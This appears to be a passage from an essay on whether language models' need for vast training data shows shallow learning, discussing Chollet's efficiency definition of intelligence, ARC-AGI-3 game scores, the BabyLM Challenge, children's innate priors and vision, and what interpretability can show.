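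The ratio is rough because Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and a lot of computer code, and because children also read. Qwen3 also learned far more facts than any 12-year-old knows, and the amount of text a company uses is not the minimum that a model needs.

### The slow chess master

Suppose a teacher shows two pupils how to do long division. One can solve new problems after five examples, and the other needs 5,000. The teacher might well suspect that the second pupil is memorizing cases instead of following the method, since a pupil who has grasped a rule needs no more examples of it. A critic can argue similarly that if language models found general principles as children do, they should need roughly as much evidence. To the critic, a factor of several hundred thousand is too large to put down to slowness, so the models must be learning in a different and shallower way.

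Chen and colleagues reply that a difference in learning efficiency need not mean a difference in intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes this reply in a comment on Daily Nous and objects that the disparity between an infant and a language model is too great for the comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a language model learns through sheer amount of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepts the disparity but asks whether it makes the two kinds of learning incommensurable. Joshua Harris answers that it is at least strong evidence that they are.

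Chen's co-author Leon Bergen acknowledged to Johnson that language models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning". The disagreement is over what this difference implies.

The chess comparison is right about skill, whatever the size of the disparity, because a master who had needed 320,000 years would still play just as well. But most people would say that the one-year master had more talent for chess, and might call this a difference in intelligence. Freschi's complaint is different, because she uses the disparity as a clue to what the model has learned. The dispute therefore mixes two independent claims, that learning efficiently is part of being intelligent, and that learning inefficiently is evidence of having learned something shallow.

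### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known argument for the first claim is in the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet points out that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. High skill may then reflect the developer's work or the volume of data more than the system's own ability. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, with only a small fraction of the game's characters. When the public could play against it, a few teams soon found ways to win repeatedly.

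Chollet concludes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights for different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)],

where priors are what the system knew at the start. Some invented numbers show how it applies to the chess masters. If the difficulty is 12 for both, each began with priors worth 2 and they needed 1 and 10 years of experience, the fast learner scores 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and the slow one 12 ÷ 12 = 1. They play equally well, but by this measure one is four times as intelligent.

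The argument explains what is wrong with Block's lookup table, which has every reply built in and learns nothing. It is less convincing as an account of everything people mean by intelligence. An elderly historian may learn a new card game slowly and still understand the French Revolution better than any of her students. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues think general intelligence may produce speed and efficiency but is not defined by them. Chollet also defines intelligence, not understanding, so a system could score badly on his measure and still grasp how the parts of a subject connect.

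### Games without instructions

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his paper to test for this kind of efficiency, and the third version of the puzzles appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes this version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small video games. The player looks at a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private to guard against special preparation.

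The score depends on how many actions a model takes to finish a level:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²,

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* the number that a fairly good first-time human player needed. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. Squaring makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

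Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, but this is partly because of how it selected the games, and an average participant would score less than 100 per cent. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

The best scores on a private set of 55 games rose very quickly:

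| 2026 | Model | With its own notes only | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revision in April. When the test came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

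The two columns of scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company. With it, a model carries only the notes it selects from turn to turn and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the earlier part of a long game.

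This difference had already caused a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 38.3 per cent from the company's own run with both memory features on. In a response published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were fair, but software made for the test was not. He had good reason to exclude such software, because a harness built by researchers at Duke University had raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

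The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players also remembered their earlier thinking. With it, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

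Other models have since caught up. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. But the ability is far from universal. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, scored 89 per cent on the first version of the test but 2.82 per cent on the third.

These results do not settle whether language models learn as efficiently as people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the count starts at the first move of the game, so it excludes the trillions of tokens a model was trained on and the human players' upbringing. The test measures how efficiently an already educated player learns something new, and by that measure the best models now match people.

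It also matters how closely the earlier education resembled the test. A company could also give a model skill at the test by generating thousands of similar games and training the model on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, but his results cannot show what data Anthropic used. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with earlier versions of the test, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

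Astra's result is still hard to reconcile with the view that a language model can learn only from enormous numbers of examples. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, about $342 a game, whereas the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and goals.

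### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Warstadt and colleagues announced, instead limits how much text a model is trained on. One track allows 100 million words, slightly more than the highest estimate for a 12-year-old, and another allows 10 million. The text includes speech to children, everyday conversation and children's books. A third track in the first round also limited the amount of text but let entrants choose it and add other data, such as images.

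Many of the tests are about grammar. A model receives a pair of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks", and passes if it gives the first a higher probability. Other tests measure whether it can answer questions about a short text.

The first round, in 2023, attracted more than 30 entries. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants presented easy material first, as a school curriculum does, but this mostly didn't help. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). In 2025 the organisers limited how many times a model could go over its training text, and added a track in which a larger model could give it feedback. New architectures and training methods again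 did best.

The results suggest that a model can learn most of English grammar without trillions of words, so the ratio of 320,000 exaggerates how much text it needs for that. But the comparison with children is still imperfect. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* found that entries which used more computing power generally did better, so some of them made up for a lack of text by training on it more intensively. Such training can repeat the same text many times, whereas a child rarely hears the same conversation even ten times. The feedback track has a similar weakness, since a teacher model trained on trillions of words can pass on some of what it learned from them.

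Knowledge of the world has proved much harder to learn than grammar. The 2024 winner did well on grammar, but scored not far above chance on basic facts about objects and people. No model trained on 100 million words comes close to matching a 12-year-old's ability to follow a film, explain a game or plan a birthday party. Perhaps the model learns badly, or the child learned most of these things from something other than words.

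### What a child has besides words

Defenders of language models often say that evolution had already done much of a child's learning. Evolution can supply a good way of learning and some useful expectations, such as that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, but it cannot have supplied many facts. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can record two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store about 2,600 times as much.

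This reply explains the disparity without removing it. If evolution gave children a better way to learn, children do learn better, as the critic said. The reply is stronger on Chollet's measure, because he counts priors against a learner. In the chess example, if both masters had begun with priors worth 20 instead of 2, their scores would have been 0.57 and 0.40, and the slow learner's extra nine years would have mattered much less.

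Children also see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At about four bytes a token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly the same amount. LeCun concludes that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. But a child's view of a room changes little from one second to the next, so most of the visual data repeats what came before. Children blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential for learning a language from relatively few words.

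In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much sight might contribute. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on what people said around him. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture about 62 per cent of the time. So a network can learn some words from a small part of one child's experience. But in the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry that used images did better than the organisers' own simple models, and researchers have yet to show that sight would close the gap.

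Touch and conversation let a child choose what to find out, which is more valuable than extra data. A child can drop a cup to see whether it breaks, or ask about the one word she did not know. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 1 and 1,000, and each example reveals whether one number is above or below it. A learner who chooses the numbers can halve the range each time and finish in 10 questions. One who receives random numbers must wait for the two on either side of the cut-off, which takes about 1,500 examples on average. Both would learn the same fact, and the second would understand it just as well. A language model in its main training is like the second learner, but a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can choose its own experiments.

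The last example is the best reply to the argument that inefficient learning implies shallow understanding, because it distinguishes the evidence a learner has access to from what the learner makes of it. Nobody knows how much of the gap between children and language models it explains.

### What the parameters can show

Interpretability research cannot establish or refute Chollet's claim that efficient learning is part of intelligence. The claim is about what "intelligence" should mean, and a network's parameters do not record how many examples it took to set them. If an engineer copied Qwen3's parameters onto another computer, the copy would give the same answers without any training of its own, and a researcher who examined both would find no difference. Research could explain how Astra works out a new game so quickly, but Chen and Chollet could both accept the explanation and still disagree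 about whether quickness matters to intelligence.

Researchers can test the claim that inefficiency is a sign of shallow learning by examining what the network has learned. Similarly, if a pupil needs 5,000 examples to learn long division, a teacher who suspects memorisation can ask to see the working. If the pupil divides correctly by a general method, the number of examples no longer matters.

The amount of training can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. The small network for modular addition went through its training sums 14,000 times, which amounts to nearly 54 million examples, far more than most pupils would need, and it ended up with a general rule. One of the Manhattan networks learned from far more routes than another but had no better map.

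A large amount of data may even lead a network to learn general rules. Morris and colleagues' language models began to generalise only when they had no room left to memorise. If this holds for larger models, Freschi is wrong to contrast recognising a pattern with learning from sheer quantity, because the quantity would be part of the reason a model learns patterns.

Other findings support the critics. Llama 3 was trained on trillions of tokens and still does arithmetic with rules of thumb that are less reliable than the method a child learns at school. In most subjects, researchers have not yet identified what a language model learned from its text. In those subjects, the amount of data the model needed is still evidence of shallow learning, but only weak evidence, because poor access to the world would also have slowed its learning.
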